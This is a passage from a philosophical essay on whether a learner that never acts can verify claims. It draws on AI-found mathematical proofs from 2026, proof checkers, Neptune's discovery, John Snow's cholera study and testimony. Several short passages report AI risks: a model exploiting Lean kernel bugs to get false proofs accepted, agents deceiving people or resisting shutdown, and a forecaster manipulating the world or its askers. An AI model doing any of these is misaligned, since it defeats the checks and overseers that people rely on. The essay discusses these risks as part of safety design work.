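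John Norton, a philosopher of physics, replies that thought experiments are arguments with picturesque details added. Anything we learn from one comes from its premises, some of which may go unstated, and from the inference. We can test this by looking for the missing premise in Galileo's thought experiment about falling stones. Suppose that speed depends only on weight, and that a tied pair never falls faster than the faster stone or slower than the slower one. Two equal stones fall at the same speed, so the pair does too. Tying on a third equal stone, or a fourth, doesn't change the speed. A stone of any multiple of the original weight must therefore fall at the original speed, as Galileo concluded.

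The argument relies mainly on the premise that speed depends only on weight, which could have been false. Charged balls in an electric field accelerate at different rates, depending on their ratio of charge to mass. If two balls have masses *m*₁ and *m*₂ and would accelerate at *a*₁ and *a*₂ by themselves, the tied pair accelerates at (*m*₁*a*₁ + *m*₂*a*₂)/(*m*₁ + *m*₂), which is between the two and involves no contradiction. Gravity could have been similar, with gold falling faster than aluminium. Physicists have therefore kept testing whether different materials fall at the same rate, and a French satellite that compared titanium with platinum found no difference to within a few parts in 10¹⁵.

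So Norton seems to be right in this case. Tamar Gendler has defended thought experiments on different grounds. She argues that an Aristotelian could have escaped Galileo's argument by making some odd claims about tied stones, and that we see how odd they are only when we imagine the case. She may well be right, but her point concerns how people come to accept a premise. The thought experiment verifies only that certain beliefs can't all be true together, not that all bodies fall alike, so it supports the power of pure thought less strongly than Cole's multiplication does.

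### The mathematical results of 2026

Such examples became much harder to treat as curiosities in 2026, when AI systems settled a series of problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

One was the Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939 and concerns polynomial maps, rules that turn a list of numbers into another list by adding and multiplying. The Jacobian determinant of a map measures how much it stretches or shrinks a tiny region around each point. If the determinant isn't zero at a point, the map can be undone near that point. The conjecture was that if the determinant has the same non-zero value everywhere, another polynomial map undoes the whole map. This is easy to prove for a single variable, because the only polynomials with a constant non-zero slope are straight lines.

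In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample on social media, which he had found using Claude Fable 5. Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* takes its title from the post. The map is short enough to print:

*F*(*x*, *y*, *z*) = ( (1 + *xy*)³*z* + *y*²(1 + *xy*)(4 + 3*xy*),
 *y* + 3*x*(1 + *xy*)²*z* + 3*xy*²(4 + 3*xy*),
 2*x* − 3*x*²*y* − *x*³*z* )

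Its determinant is −2 everywhere, but it sends the three points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) to the same point, (−1/4, 0, 0). The map therefore has no inverse, because an inverse would have to send (−1/4, 0, 0) back to all three. Readers can check the second point by hand. There *xy* = −3/2, so the first coordinate of its image is (−1/8)(13/2) + (9/4)(−1/2)(−1/2) = −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4. The other two coordinates are 0.

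In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on the blog What's new, the mathematician Terence Tao says the map is extremely quick to verify, but he thinks brute force would have been highly unlikely to find it. For a typical map of this size, the determinant would be a polynomial with more than a thousand terms, but here every term except the constant vanishes. Tao then explains why the map exists. A typical cubic polynomial is a product of three linear factors. If someone multiplies a linear polynomial by a quadratic one and shows us only the cubic, any of the three factors could have been the linear one. But if the polynomials change only slightly, we can keep track of which factor was which, so multiplication can be undone locally but not globally. The counterexample is a carefully chosen slice of this multiplication.

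Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, confirmed the result with the proof checker Isabelle. They verified the determinant and the three points, proved that the map has no polynomial inverse, and extended the counterexample to every higher dimension. The conjecture is still open for two variables.

People and models that only remember what they have read are at a disadvantage here. In *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere* (2026), the blogger John D. Cook recounts asking Claude what mathematicians had believed before the counterexample. Claude replied that nobody had found a counterexample, which is what one would expect from text written before July. But anyone with the formula can do the calculation and find that the older text is out of date.

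Another result concerned the unit distance problem, which asks how many pairs among *n* points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In a large square grid with unit spacing, almost every point has four neighbours at distance 1, which gives about 2*n* pairs. If we shrink the grid so that five steps make one unit, almost every point has twelve such neighbours, because three steps one way and four the other also cover that distance (3² + 4² = 5²). That gives about 6*n* pairs. Larger grids allow distances that arise in even more ways. Paul Erdős conjectured in 1946 that no arrangement does much better, meaning that for every positive ε, the number of pairs stays below *n*^(1+ε) once *n* is large enough.

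In May 2026 an OpenAI model proved this false. For some fixed ε and arbitrarily large *n*, there are arrangements with more pairs than Erdős's bound allows. The critic Gary Marcus, in *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest headlines* (2026), quotes OpenAI's statement that mathematicians had believed for nearly 80 years that the best solutions looked roughly like square grids, and calls the result "clearly impressive". The proof covers infinitely many arrangements, so checking it required following the argument, not just doing a short calculation. The Decoder reported that nine outside mathematicians had done so.

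### A proof about every possible method

The proof of VP ≠ VNP, which Anthropic and then OpenAI released on 23 November 2026, is perhaps the best example for those who think reasoning alone can produce knowledge. It is about two quantities computed from a square table of numbers, the permanent and the determinant. For both, we choose one number from each row without using any column twice, multiply the chosen numbers, and repeat this for every possible choice. The permanent is the sum of these products. The determinant is the same sum except that half of the products get a minus sign. Naru News' *What is the VP ≠ VNP conjecture* (2026) gives the example of a table with 1 and 2 in the top row and 3 and 4 in the bottom row. Its permanent is 1×4 + 2×3 = 10 and its determinant is 1×4 − 2×3 = −2.

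A 20 × 20 table has about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ of these products. Because of the minus signs, a known method can find the determinant in roughly 160,000 steps. Nobody had found a comparable shortcut for the permanent, and in 1979 Leslie Valiant conjectured that there isn't one, at least for methods that only add and multiply.

According to *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), a post by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow on Computational Complexity, Anthropic's paper proved that any such method for an *n* × *n* table needs at least 2^(*c*(log *n*)^(4/3)) steps, where *c* is some positive constant. For large enough *n*, this is more than *n*^*k* for any fixed *k*. With logarithms to base 2, *n*^*k* equals 2^(*k* log *n*), so we can compare the exponents *c*(log *n*)^(4/3) and *k* log *n*. Dividing both by log *n* leaves *c*(log *n*)^(1/3) and *k*. The first grows without bound as *n* increases, so it eventually exceeds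 *k*.

Trial and error could not have established this. Someone could test a billion methods for computing the permanent and find them all slow, and the next one might still be fast. The proof rules out infinitely many methods at once. Sutton's robot can learn whether it can sit on a particular chair by trying, but it can't learn that way that no possible chair has a certain property.

The proof also changed people's confidence in claims it doesn't settle. Fortnow points out that it does not imply P ≠ NP, the more famous conjecture that some problems with easily checked solutions are hard to solve. But the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, wrote that his confidence in P ≠ NP had risen from 95% to 96%. A perfect reasoner would give P ≠ NP a probability of either 0 or 1, but probabilities in between make sense for everyone else, and a new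 proof can be evidence much as a new measurement can.

A proof can contradict what experts expect. The best possible method for multiplying two *n* × *n* tables takes roughly *n*^ω steps, and the value of ω had been unknown since the late 1960s, when Volker Strassen showed that it was below 3. Aaronson had often heard colleagues say they were extremely confident that it was 2. He then reported in a post called *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026) that OpenAI had proved it is exactly 9/4.

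### What a proof checker does

*Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic's proof consisted of a 70-page paper and about 73,000 lines of code for the proof checker Lean. Anthropic released the proof before any human mathematician had checked it, so at first only a program had verified it.

A proof checker works with a small set of rules. One rule, for example, lets it add "*Q*" to the list of things proved if "*P*" and "if *P* then *Q*" are already on the list. It checks that a rule permits each step of the proof, and rejects the proof if any step fails. This requires no insight, but the proof must be very detailed. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* explains that people skip obvious steps when they write for each other, but Lean needs to see all of them. The company's formal proof of that theorem came to 13 million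 lines.

The part of Lean that everyone has to trust is a fairly small program called the kernel. In *Riemann con leche* (2026), the programmer Joachim Breitner recounts that AI models became very good at finding bugs in the kernel during 2026. People feared that an AI might exploit a bug to get a false proof accepted, though Breitner hadn't seen one try unless someone had asked it to. The usual protection is to run several checkers written by different people, which are unlikely to share a bug. Breitner went further and built a checker with a formal proof of correctness. Mathematicians used it in November to check the AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

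A checker can't determine whether the statement it has checked is the one people care about. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, illustrates this with Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ never equals *c*ⁿ if *a*, *b* and *c* are positive whole numbers and *n* is at least 3. Someone writing this in Lean could easily use its natural numbers and forget that they include zero, which makes the statement false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean would never accept a proof of that statement, but a misstated theorem that happened to be true would produce no warning. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October, 290 of them with Lean code. In about 38 of those 290, the code did not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI hadn't claimed that it did. Somebody still has to read the statement, which is usually much easier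 than reading the proof, although for some theorems the definitions alone take thousands of lines.

### Whether running a checker counts as acting

A defender of the four-step argument can point out that running Lean is a physical action, and that nobody can be sure of the result beforehand. Someone who submits a proof is in effect predicting that Lean will accept it, and the prediction may fail. Cole's multiplication was a test in the same sense, because the product could have come out wrong.

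This preserves step 2, because checking a proof fits the definition of a test. A mathematician who says that proofs have nothing to do with prediction is therefore overstating the case. It also preserves step 3, but only if "action" means computing, as "verification" does when Sutton applies it to a chess program's search. Running Lean changes the state of a computer, but the theorem isn't about that computer. If a faulty memory chip caused Lean to reject a correct proof, we would learn something about the chip and nothing about permanents. Nobody can change a mathematical fact to see what would follow. So the stronger reading of step 3, that the knower must intervene in whatever the claim is about, fails for mathematics.

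The bugs in Lean's kernel support the pragmatists' point that our confidence in a long formal proof depends partly on our experience that proof checkers work. But mathematicians' confidence in their own memories also depends partly on experience, and few people conclude from this that mathematics is an experimental science.

### Whether training against checkers counts as acting

Another objection is that these systems may have become good at mathematics through trial and error, and that a model trained only on text might never have found the proofs. *Formal Mathematical Reasoning* (2024) describes two earlier Google DeepMind systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry, in which a language model proposed steps and a formal system carried them out, producing reliable new training data. The companies haven't published everything about how they trained the systems behind the 2026 results, but trial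 and error is now a standard part of training reasoning models, so it probably played a part.

If so, the 2026 proofs are not counterexamples to the four-step argument's conclusion, which is about purely passive learners. The objection also gives some support to step 4, since the model made its own attempts and learned from its own mistakes. This seems to seriously limit what the proofs show. The Jacobian counterexample is not good evidence that text alone is enough.

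But the objection is about how a system acquires a skill, not how anyone verifies a particular claim. During training, the checkers scored attempts at other problems. That feedback may have made the model better at mathematics, but the validity of the proof of VP ≠ VNP depends only on its own steps. The proof would be just as good if a model had produced it by luck, and a reader can check it without the training. The trial and error also required no contact with the world outside the computer, which defenders of action usually consider necessary.

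Some evidence also comes from systems that learned passively. Lombrozo describes work on why writing out intermediate steps helps language models. The researchers trained models on data in which closely related variables appeared together but more distant ones did not. When asked about two variables that had never appeared together in training, the models answered more accurately if they worked through the variables in between. So a model can learn local connections passively and then reach a conclusion that was not in its data. These conclusions are smaller than the ones from 2026, and nobody knows how far such a model could go without trial and error.

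### Why the method does not carry over to facts about the world

Proof works in mathematics because a theorem needs nothing beyond its axioms. But deduction from logic and arithmetic can't settle a contingent fact, meaning one that could have been otherwise. For example, it can't show whether a drug cures a disease, because neither answer involves a contradiction.

Physicists can add assumptions about the world and reason from those. *Autonomous formalisation of finite-dimensional quantum mechanics grounded in axiomatic foundations* (Koppens, 2026) describes an AI system that did this for a standard textbook on quantum computing. Starting from the book, a body of mathematics and the postulates of quantum mechanics, the system translated 505 of the 509 items within its scope into Lean and corrected 24 errors. The library keeps the physical postulates separate from the mathematics, so readers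 can see exactly where the physics comes in and what Lean can't check. Lean can confirm that a result follows from the postulates, but not that the postulates are true of nature.

Newton's laws of motion and gravity would pass the same test. Someone could formalise them and derive an orbit for Mercury, and every checker would accept the derivation. But in the nineteenth century, astronomers found by observation that Mercury departs slightly from that orbit.

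Deduction can produce new knowledge about the world when someone already knows the premises, as Masley's estimate about avocado toast did on a trivial scale. But doubt about each premise adds to doubt about the conclusion. If an argument needs ten independent premises, each with a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all are true is about 60%. A mathematical proof can have a million steps and still be as certain as its axioms, but an argument about a new drug with even fifty uncertain steps would be nearly worthless without a check along the way. Language models have predicted the results of laboratory experiments by drawing on published research, and no proof checker can confirm such a prediction. The premises, and any later check on the conclusion, have to come from somebody's contact with the world, though perhaps only from watching it or reading what others saw.

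## The case that observation and other people's reports are enough

Astronomers can't move a planet to see what happens, but they have tested precise predictions about planets by looking at the sky. Geologists have tested claims about events that ended long before there were people. If these checks count as verification, the strong version of step 3 fails. Some people go further and hold that a learner doesn't even need to observe, because other people's reports are enough.

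### Neptune

By the 1840s Uranus was clearly not where Newton's theory predicted, even after astronomers allowed for the pull of Jupiter and Saturn. They considered whether the older observations were inaccurate, a comet had hit Uranus, it had a massive moon, or gravity worked differently so far from the Sun (Krajnović, 2016, *The contrivance of Neptune*). Existing records were enough to rule out several of these explanations. A collision, for example, would have changed the orbit once, but the errors kept changing. The French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier assumed that an unseen planet was pulling on Uranus, and worked backwards from the errors to where it had to be.

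Le Verrier then wrote to Johann Galle, an assistant at the Berlin Observatory, asking him to look for the planet. The letter arrived on 23 September 1846, and *That Star Is Not on the Map* (2021) reconstructs that night's search. Galle and a student, Heinrich d'Arrest, spent about an hour looking for an object with a visible disc, as Le Verrier had suggested, and found nothing. Then d'Arrest remembered that the director might have a newer and more complete star chart. Galle called out the stars he could see and d'Arrest checked them against the chart, until Galle described one that wasn't on it. By the next night it had moved, as a planet would, and Galle wrote to Le Verrier, "The planet whose position you had indicated really exists."

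According to *Des premiers travaux de Le Verrier à la découverte de Neptune* (2017), Le Verrier predicted a longitude of 326°32′ for Neptune, and the observed value was 327°24′. The difference is 52 arcminutes, less than two widths of the full moon. A longitude picked at random would have had about a 1 in 200 chance of being that close.

Still, the test confirmed less than people first thought. Le Verrier predicted a planet that was on average 36 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is and took 217 years to complete an orbit. The real figures are about 30 times and 165 years. The Harvard mathematician Benjamin Peirce called the discovery "a happy accident". Krajnović thinks this is too harsh, because the predicted orbit was elongated and came fairly close to the real one during the years that mattered most. But Galle had checked only where the planet was that week, so his success was weak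 evidence about the rest of its orbit.

The correct orbit came from old records. Sears Cook Walker of the US Naval Observatory searched earlier catalogues for stars that fitted a first rough orbit for Neptune. He found one that the French astronomer Lalande had recorded in May 1795, which was missing from later catalogues and no longer visible at that position. Lalande had seen it on two nights and marked it as doubtful because it seemed to have moved. Checking the rough orbit against Lalande's record tested it, even though the observation was half a century old and Walker found it in a book.

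### Traces of the past

In *Historical science, experimental science, and the scientific method*, the philosopher Carol Cleland (2001) argues that scientists can test hypotheses about past events that nobody can observe, such as the extinction of the dinosaurs. She says they test several competing hypotheses at once by searching for a "smoking gun", meaning a trace that one of the hypotheses explains better than the others do. She disagrees with Henry Gee, an editor at the journal *Nature*, who argued in 1999 that hypotheses about the remote past are unscientific because no experiment can test them.

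Before 1980, the proposed causes of the dinosaurs' extinction included disease, climate change, volcanoes and a meteorite. Then geologists found a lot of iridium in the layer of rock that marks the end of the dinosaurs' era. Iridium is rare at the Earth's surface but common in meteorites. It is also common deep inside the Earth, so the discovery did not rule out volcanoes. Shocked quartz, which forms under extreme pressure, was much stronger evidence for a meteorite, because no known volcanic process could have produced so much of it. Geologists still had to show that the dinosaurs had died out fairly quickly around the time of the impact.

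Cleland uses an idea from the philosopher David Lewis, the asymmetry of overdetermination, to explain why this method works. A volcanic eruption leaves ash, pumice and masses of basalt, and a small sample of these is enough to show that it happened. Predicting an eruption is much harder, because it depends on many conditions, some of which may be unknown. Similarly, a murderer trying to hide the crime has to remove every footprint, fingerprint and flake of skin, but could have prevented all of these traces by not firing the gun. Historical scientists reason from effects to causes, where there is usually more evidence than they need. Experimenters reason from causes to effects, and spend much of their time checking that an overlooked condition isn't responsible for the result. Cleland concludes that neither method is inferior.

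One weakness of this argument is that an event can leave many traces without leaving any that people can use to answer a particular question. The ash may show that a volcano erupted but not what set it off. Cleland accepts that traces fade and sometimes disappear. An experimenter with an unclear result can run another experiment, while a geologist has to hope that a trace that would settle the question has survived. This disadvantage means that some claims about the past will probably never be checked, but it doesn't weaken the checks that succeed.

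Historical science may challenge step 2 more than step 3. Cleland, in *Prediction & explanation in historical natural science*, says that scientists typically judge hypotheses about the distant past by how well they explain puzzling associations among traces, whereas experimenters judge hypotheses by whether their predictions succeed. If so, scientists can check a claim without predicting anything. But explanations are easy to invent once the facts are known, so a defender of step 2 can reasonably ask for more. Turner (2013), in *Historical geology*, thinks Cleland's account fits much of historical geology but takes too narrow a view of prediction. At least one striking prediction did follow from the meteorite hypothesis, which was that a large enough impact should have left an enormous crater. Geologists identified one of the right age in Mexico about a decade later.

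### John Snow and the water companies

Claims about causes are harder to check by observation, because a suspected cause often occurs alongside other things that could explain the effect. Occasionally, though, circumstances separate the suspected cause from those other things.

In the 1850s many experts blamed cholera on foul air, but the London doctor John Snow thought that people caught it by swallowing sewage in their drinking water. In much of south London, two water companies had laid pipes along the same streets. Both had taken water from the sewage-filled part of the Thames during the epidemic of 1849. The Lambeth Company later moved its intake upriver, beyond the reach of London's sewage, but the Southwark and Vauxhall Company did not. Next-door neighbours often had different suppliers, because an owner or tenant had picked one when the companies were competing for customers. This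 made it possible to compare clean and dirty water within the same streets. Comparing separate districts would not have settled the question, because they might also have differed in wealth, crowding and air.

When cholera returned in 1854, Snow obtained the addresses of people who had died and set out to learn which company supplied each house. Tenants often had no idea. Snow therefore took water home and added silver nitrate, which reveals salt, and the Southwark and Vauxhall water turned out to contain about forty times as much salt as the other. With a colleague's help, he arrived at these figures for the first seven weeks:

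| Company | Houses supplied | Cholera deaths | Deaths per 10,000 houses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Southwark and Vauxhall | 40,046 | 1,263 | 315 |
| Lambeth | 26,107 | 98 | 37.5 |

The death rate was more than eight times as high in houses with the dirtier water. The ratio fell to about five in the official returns for the next seven weeks, and Snow attributed the drop to cholera also spreading in other ways as the epidemic went on. The change in deaths since 1849 fit the same pattern. In districts that only the Southwark and Vauxhall Company supplied, deaths rose from 2,261 in 1849 to 2,458 in 1854. In districts that both companies supplied, they fell from 3,905 to 2,547.

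In *A Modern Statistical Re-Analysis of John Snow's 1854 South London 'Grand Experiment'*, Coleman (2020) applied current statistical methods to the data and agreed with Snow that water was the main cause. Other researchers have accused Snow of serious conceptual mistakes in a follow-up study from 1856, but Coleman argues in *Re-Evaluating John Snow's 1856 South London Study* (2020) that they misread the study.

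The Lambeth Company had in effect carried out do(water = clean) for some houses but not for the houses next door. The company did intervene, as defenders of step 3 can fairly point out, but it wasn't testing a theory of cholera. The intervention didn't have to come from a person either, since Snow could have learned just as much if a landslide had diverted clean water into one company's pipes.

### Whether looking is already acting

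Another reply is that all of these people were acting. Galle pointed a telescope, geologists dug up rocks and took them to laboratories, and Snow went from door to door. Snow even intervened in the strict sense when he added silver nitrate to water to see how it would change. But he changed a small sample of water, and his claim was about who got cholera. Like someone running a proof checker, he was acting on what he used to check the claim.

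Step 3 is much more plausible if it claims only that checking requires looking. But a program that decides which files to open also meets that requirement.

Even the weaker version may be too strong, because one person can make the observations and another can make the discovery from them. James Challis, the director of the Cambridge Observatory, was also searching for the new planet in the summer of 1846. He recorded it on 4 August and again on 12 August. When he compared the two nights to check his method, he stopped at star number 39, satisfied that the method was working. Number 49 was Neptune, which had moved between the two nights. Challis had already taken every action the discovery required, so a clerk with his lists and no telescope could have discovered Neptune six weeks before Galle did.

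Choosing where to look is still a great advantage. Galle needed only one night because he knew where to point the telescope, and a clerk can't fill a gap in the lists. Passive learners do best when somebody has recorded everything in some area without knowing which part would matter. D'Arrest's chart was such a record. The astronomer Friedrich Bessel had proposed in 1824 that volunteers map all the stars near the planets' paths down to a certain brightness, and the whole set of charts took 34 years. Galle told Le Verrier that the chart was the main reason the search had been easy.

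### Learning from what people say

The imaginary clerk would have had to rely on Challis's reports of what was in the sky. Philosophers call such reports testimony, whether spoken or written, and most of what anyone knows about history or science comes from it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* describes a dispute about when we are justified in believing what other people tell us. Reductionists think we need positive reasons to consider the speaker reliable, and that those reasons can't ultimately rest on more testimony. Their opponents think we may believe what people tell us unless we have some reason for doubt. If the reductionists are right, a learner that has only text would struggle to justify believing what it reads, because it can only check one person's claims against another's. If their opponents are right, it can start by believing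 what it reads and then revise when the claims conflict. Reductionism also raises a problem for people, because three-year-olds haven't confirmed enough of what their parents say to have the reasons reductionism requires, yet they seem to learn a great deal from them.

Philosophers also disagree about whether testimony can create knowledge or only pass it on. On the transmission view, you can know something on a speaker's word only if the speaker knows it. Jennifer Lackey's best-known counterexample is Stella, a creationist teacher. Stella has read the textbooks and tells her class that *Homo sapiens* evolved from *Homo erectus*, but she doesn't believe it, so she doesn't know it. Her pupils believe her, and Lackey argues that they now know it even though Stella doesn't.

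Defenders of the transmission view answer that someone earlier in the chain did know, namely the scientists whose work is in the textbooks. Stella passes on their knowledge without having it herself. This reply doesn't work as well for another of Lackey's cases. An eye doctor tells Persia that her eye drops will make her vision unreliable for three hours. They don't, but Persia has no way of knowing that. She ignores the warning, sees a badger in the car park, and later tells her friend Fred about it. Persia's belief is unjustified because she had good reason to distrust her eyes. Fred has no such reason, and he has good reasons to trust Persia. If Fred knows there was a badger, he is the first person to know it.

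So testimony can perhaps create knowledge, but not without some other source, which here was Persia's eyesight. Fred's belief would be worthless if Persia's eyes hadn't been working properly.

A language model could be in Stella's position. Even if it believes nothing, its users might learn things from it that the people who wrote its training text knew. But if its answer is new to the world, none of those writers knew it, so anyone who holds the transmission view must say that users don't know the answer until they have some other reason to believe it.

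Even if testimony only passes knowledge on, a reader can combine claims from two writers and infer something that neither of them knew. Walker did this with Lalande's star, and others have made discoveries by combining published papers.

### Agreement between reports

Comparing Alice with Bill and Carly can also achieve more than the image of a circle suggests. Suppose a learner starts with even odds that a claim is true, and each source gives the right answer 80% of the time, whether the claim is true or false. Alice is then four times as likely to say the claim is true when it is true (0.8) as when it is false (0.2). If she says it is true, the odds become 4 to 1, a probability of 80%.

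If Bill and Carly independently report the same thing, the chance of getting all three reports is 0.8³ = 0.512 if the claim is true and 0.2³ = 0.008 if it is false. The odds that the claim is true are then 64 to 1, a probability of about 98.5%. But if Bill and Carly copied Alice, they would have agreed with her whether or not she was right, so their reports add no evidence and the odds stay at 4 to 1. If each of them had an even chance of copying Alice and otherwise answered independently, three matching reports would give odds of 9 to 1, a probability of 90%.

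Sources can fail to be independent even if nobody copies. John Couch Adams, working in Cambridge, had also calculated a position for the unseen planet, and it was close enough to Le Verrier's to help persuade George Airy, the Astronomer Royal, to have Challis search for it. Both men were right that there was a planet in roughly that direction, but both wrongly put its average distance from the Sun at 36 or 37 times the Earth's because they had started from the same rule of thumb about how planets are spaced. Otto Struve, at an observatory near St Petersburg, seems to have valued an independent check. He recalled in his autobiography that when his father brought him the planet's position from Berlin, he asked to hear no more and found the planet himself within a quarter of an hour. *That Star Is Not on the Map* notes that some of Struve's recollections don't fit the letters from the time.

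A learner that has only text can sometimes detect copying, because copyists reproduce mistakes. Scholars who edit ancient works use shared errors to trace which manuscripts descend from which, since two scribes are unlikely to make the same unusual mistake independently.

A learner will find it harder to work out from text alone how reliable the sources are. If two independent sources are each right 80% of the time, they agree on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of yes-or-no questions. Two sources that are each right only 20% of the time also agree on 68%, so the learner can't tell from the rate of agreement which pair it has. To do that, it needs at least a few answers that it can trust for some other reason. Arithmetic could supply some, because the learner can check a writer's sums itself, but a writer who adds correctly may still be wrong about other subjects.

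### Whether predicting text is a test

During training, a language model only tests its predictions of what somebody wrote. Whether such a test also provides evidence about the world depends on why that person wrote it.

A model trained on everything people had written by 22 September 1846 could be tested on Galle's letter to Le Verrier. After "the planet whose position you had indicated", it would have to assign a probability to "really exists". Galle would have written something else if he had found nothing. If the model gave "really exists" a high probability because it had followed Le Verrier's calculation, it would have passed almost the same test as Le Verrier.

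Suppose the model has to complete a sentence about lemmings throwing themselves off cliffs. It will probably succeed, because people have repeated this myth for generations. But they would have written the same sentence whether or not lemmings do it. As with Bill and Carly, the strength of the evidence depends on how much more likely the words are if the claim is true than if it is false. That ratio is very large for Galle's letter but close to 1 for the lemming sentence, so the correct prediction is hardly any evidence about lemmings.

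Checking predictions against unseen text therefore gives evidence about the world to the extent that the writer would have written something else if the facts had been different. The best text for this is close to a measurement. For example, the next entry in a weather station's log tests a forecast about as well as reading the thermometer would. Text is much less useful when writers repeat each other, guess, lie, or leave out searches that found nothing.

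The usual measure of error also gives very little weight to the words that matter. Suppose Galle's letter had 200 words, and one model gave "exists" a probability of 0.9 while another gave it 0.1. The first model's error on that word is lower by about 2.2. But if the second model's error is lower by 0.02 on each of the other 199 words, perhaps because it better predicts how astronomers address each other, then, like the elbow motor predictor that predicted nothing, it would have the lower total error despite being wrong about the planet.

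Published accounts of Le Verrier's next planet were wrong for years. To explain oddities in Mercury's orbit, he again proposed unseen matter, this time closer to the Sun, and in 1859 an amateur astronomer announced that he had seen a planet there. The press named it Vulcan. A model trained to predict the newspapers of 1860 would have made better predictions by assuming that Vulcan existed. Nobody ever saw it again, and in 1915 Einstein accounted for Mercury's orbit by changing the theory of gravity. A careful reader in 1860 could have noticed that the sighting rested on one man's word, but could not have learned from the newspapers whether he was right, because other astronomers still had to look for the planet themselves.

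## The case that one party can act while another learns

Astronomers kept looking for Vulcan, and people who had never used a telescope eventually learned from their searches that it wasn't there. Most people also learned about Neptune from other people's observations. Even Le Verrier found out from a letter that the planet he had predicted existed. Somebody had to look, but it would be odd to say that Le Verrier didn't know Neptune existed until he had seen it himself.

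People who start from cases like these accept that verifying some claims requires somebody to act. They reject only step 4, which says that the knower must be the one who acts. If they are right, a system that never acts could still help make discoveries, as long as somebody else runs the experiments and passes on the results.

### A scientist that runs no experiments

The most developed plan for such a system is Scientist AI, which Bengio, Cohen and colleagues proposed in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), mainly for safety. They worry that a very capable AI with goals of its own could deceive people or resist being switched off. In their account, an agent is dangerous only if it has intelligence, goals and the means to act on them. Scientist AI would have the intelligence but no goals, and its only outputs would be probabilities.

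In this design, a world model generates theories that could explain the data, and an inference machine uses those theories to answer questions. Neither runs experiments. In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, a talk about the project, Bengio compared the system to "a theoretical scientist not an experimental scientist".

A theorist can still suggest experiments. Suppose a plant is dying, and fungus and salty soil are equally likely explanations. Fungicide would save the plant with a probability of 90% if the problem is fungus and 10% if it is salt. Fresh soil would save it with a probability of 90% either way. At the start there is 1 bit of uncertainty about the explanation, as with a fair coin. After the fungicide, whether or not the plant recovers, one explanation will have a probability of 90% and the other 10%. The remaining uncertainty is

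−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits

so the experiment gains about 0.53 bits. Fresh soil gains nothing, because both explanations predict the same result. Someone who only wanted to save the plant would choose the fresh soil, but a system that ranks experiments by how much they would reveal would recommend the fungicide.

Bengio and colleagues would train a separate program to suggest informative experiments, using outcomes that the system simulates from its own theories. The system would take part in every stage of research except carrying out the experiments, the one stage that requires acting in the world. People would run them and add the results to the data, and the cycle would start again.

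### Turning texts into evidence

A model that learns to continue texts will complete a popular myth as readily as a fact. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose changing the data before training to deal with this. Software would rewrite each source as a statement that is true even if its author was wrong. "There is a planet inside Mercury's orbit" would become something like "An amateur astronomer claimed in 1859 that there is a planet inside Mercury's orbit", with the source and date attached. Only direct measurements, proved statements and program outputs would be stated as plain facts.

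The system that learns from these records is called the Predictor. It outputs probabilities for claims and does not choose its outputs for their effects. During training, it has to explain why each author wrote what they wrote. The candidate explanations must always include that the claim is true, and can also include others, such as that the author made a mistake or wanted to persuade somebody.

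Vulcan shows how this could work. Suppose the Predictor initially gives the planet a probability of 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, and the astronomer was five times as likely to report a sighting if the planet existed as if it didn't. His report raises the odds to 5 to 4, or about 56%. If a hundred newspapers repeat the story, the odds should barely change, because his report explains all of them. Now suppose three other astronomers search independently and report finding nothing, and each would have had a 60% chance of seeing the planet if it were there. The odds become 5 × 0.4³ to 4, or 0.32 to 4, and the probability falls to about 7%. The Predictor has learned from the astronomers' searches, without making any of its own, that Vulcan probably doesn't exist.

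The general target of training is the Bayesian posterior, which is the probability that each claim should have once all the data are taken into account:

*P*ₙ(*y* | *x*) = *P*₀(*y* | *x*, *D*ₙ)

Here *y* is the claim, *x* is any background the question supplies, *D*ₙ is the set of *n* records, and *P*₀ is the prior, meaning the probabilities before any records arrive. The prior covers a wide range of causal models and gives shorter ones higher probability. In the 2025 version, a theory that takes 10 more bits to write down starts out 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times less probable. Nobody could calculate the posterior exactly for so many claims, so a neural network would approximate it. A second component, the Explainer, can improve the answer to a difficult question by proposing intermediate claims, much as a proof sketch can make someone more confident in a conjecture.

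The design also accounts for how a record got into the data. If newspapers print sightings and ignore failed searches, the Predictor should predict reports of sightings even if there is no planet.

Agreement between sources can't show how reliable they are, so it helps that the Predictor has some measurements and proofs to check them against. But it may have few of these for subjects such as politics or history, where it would have to apply what it learned from the sciences. Bengio and colleagues assume that it will, partly because a single fact can often explain many people's reports more simply than a separate story about each person, but they acknowledge that this needs testing. Much also depends on the software that rewrites the sources, for which they give only requirements, not a finished method.

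### Why the Predictor may not learn from its effects

Bengio and colleagues train the Predictor on a fixed set of records and score it only on how well it explains them. They rule out letting it answer questions and rewarding it for answers that turn out well, because a system rewarded for accurate forecasts could earn more by making the world easier to forecast or by influencing the people who ask the questions. They also rule out choosing between two versions of the Predictor by checking which did better after release. People may record what happened after release, but only as ordinary data for a later round of training.

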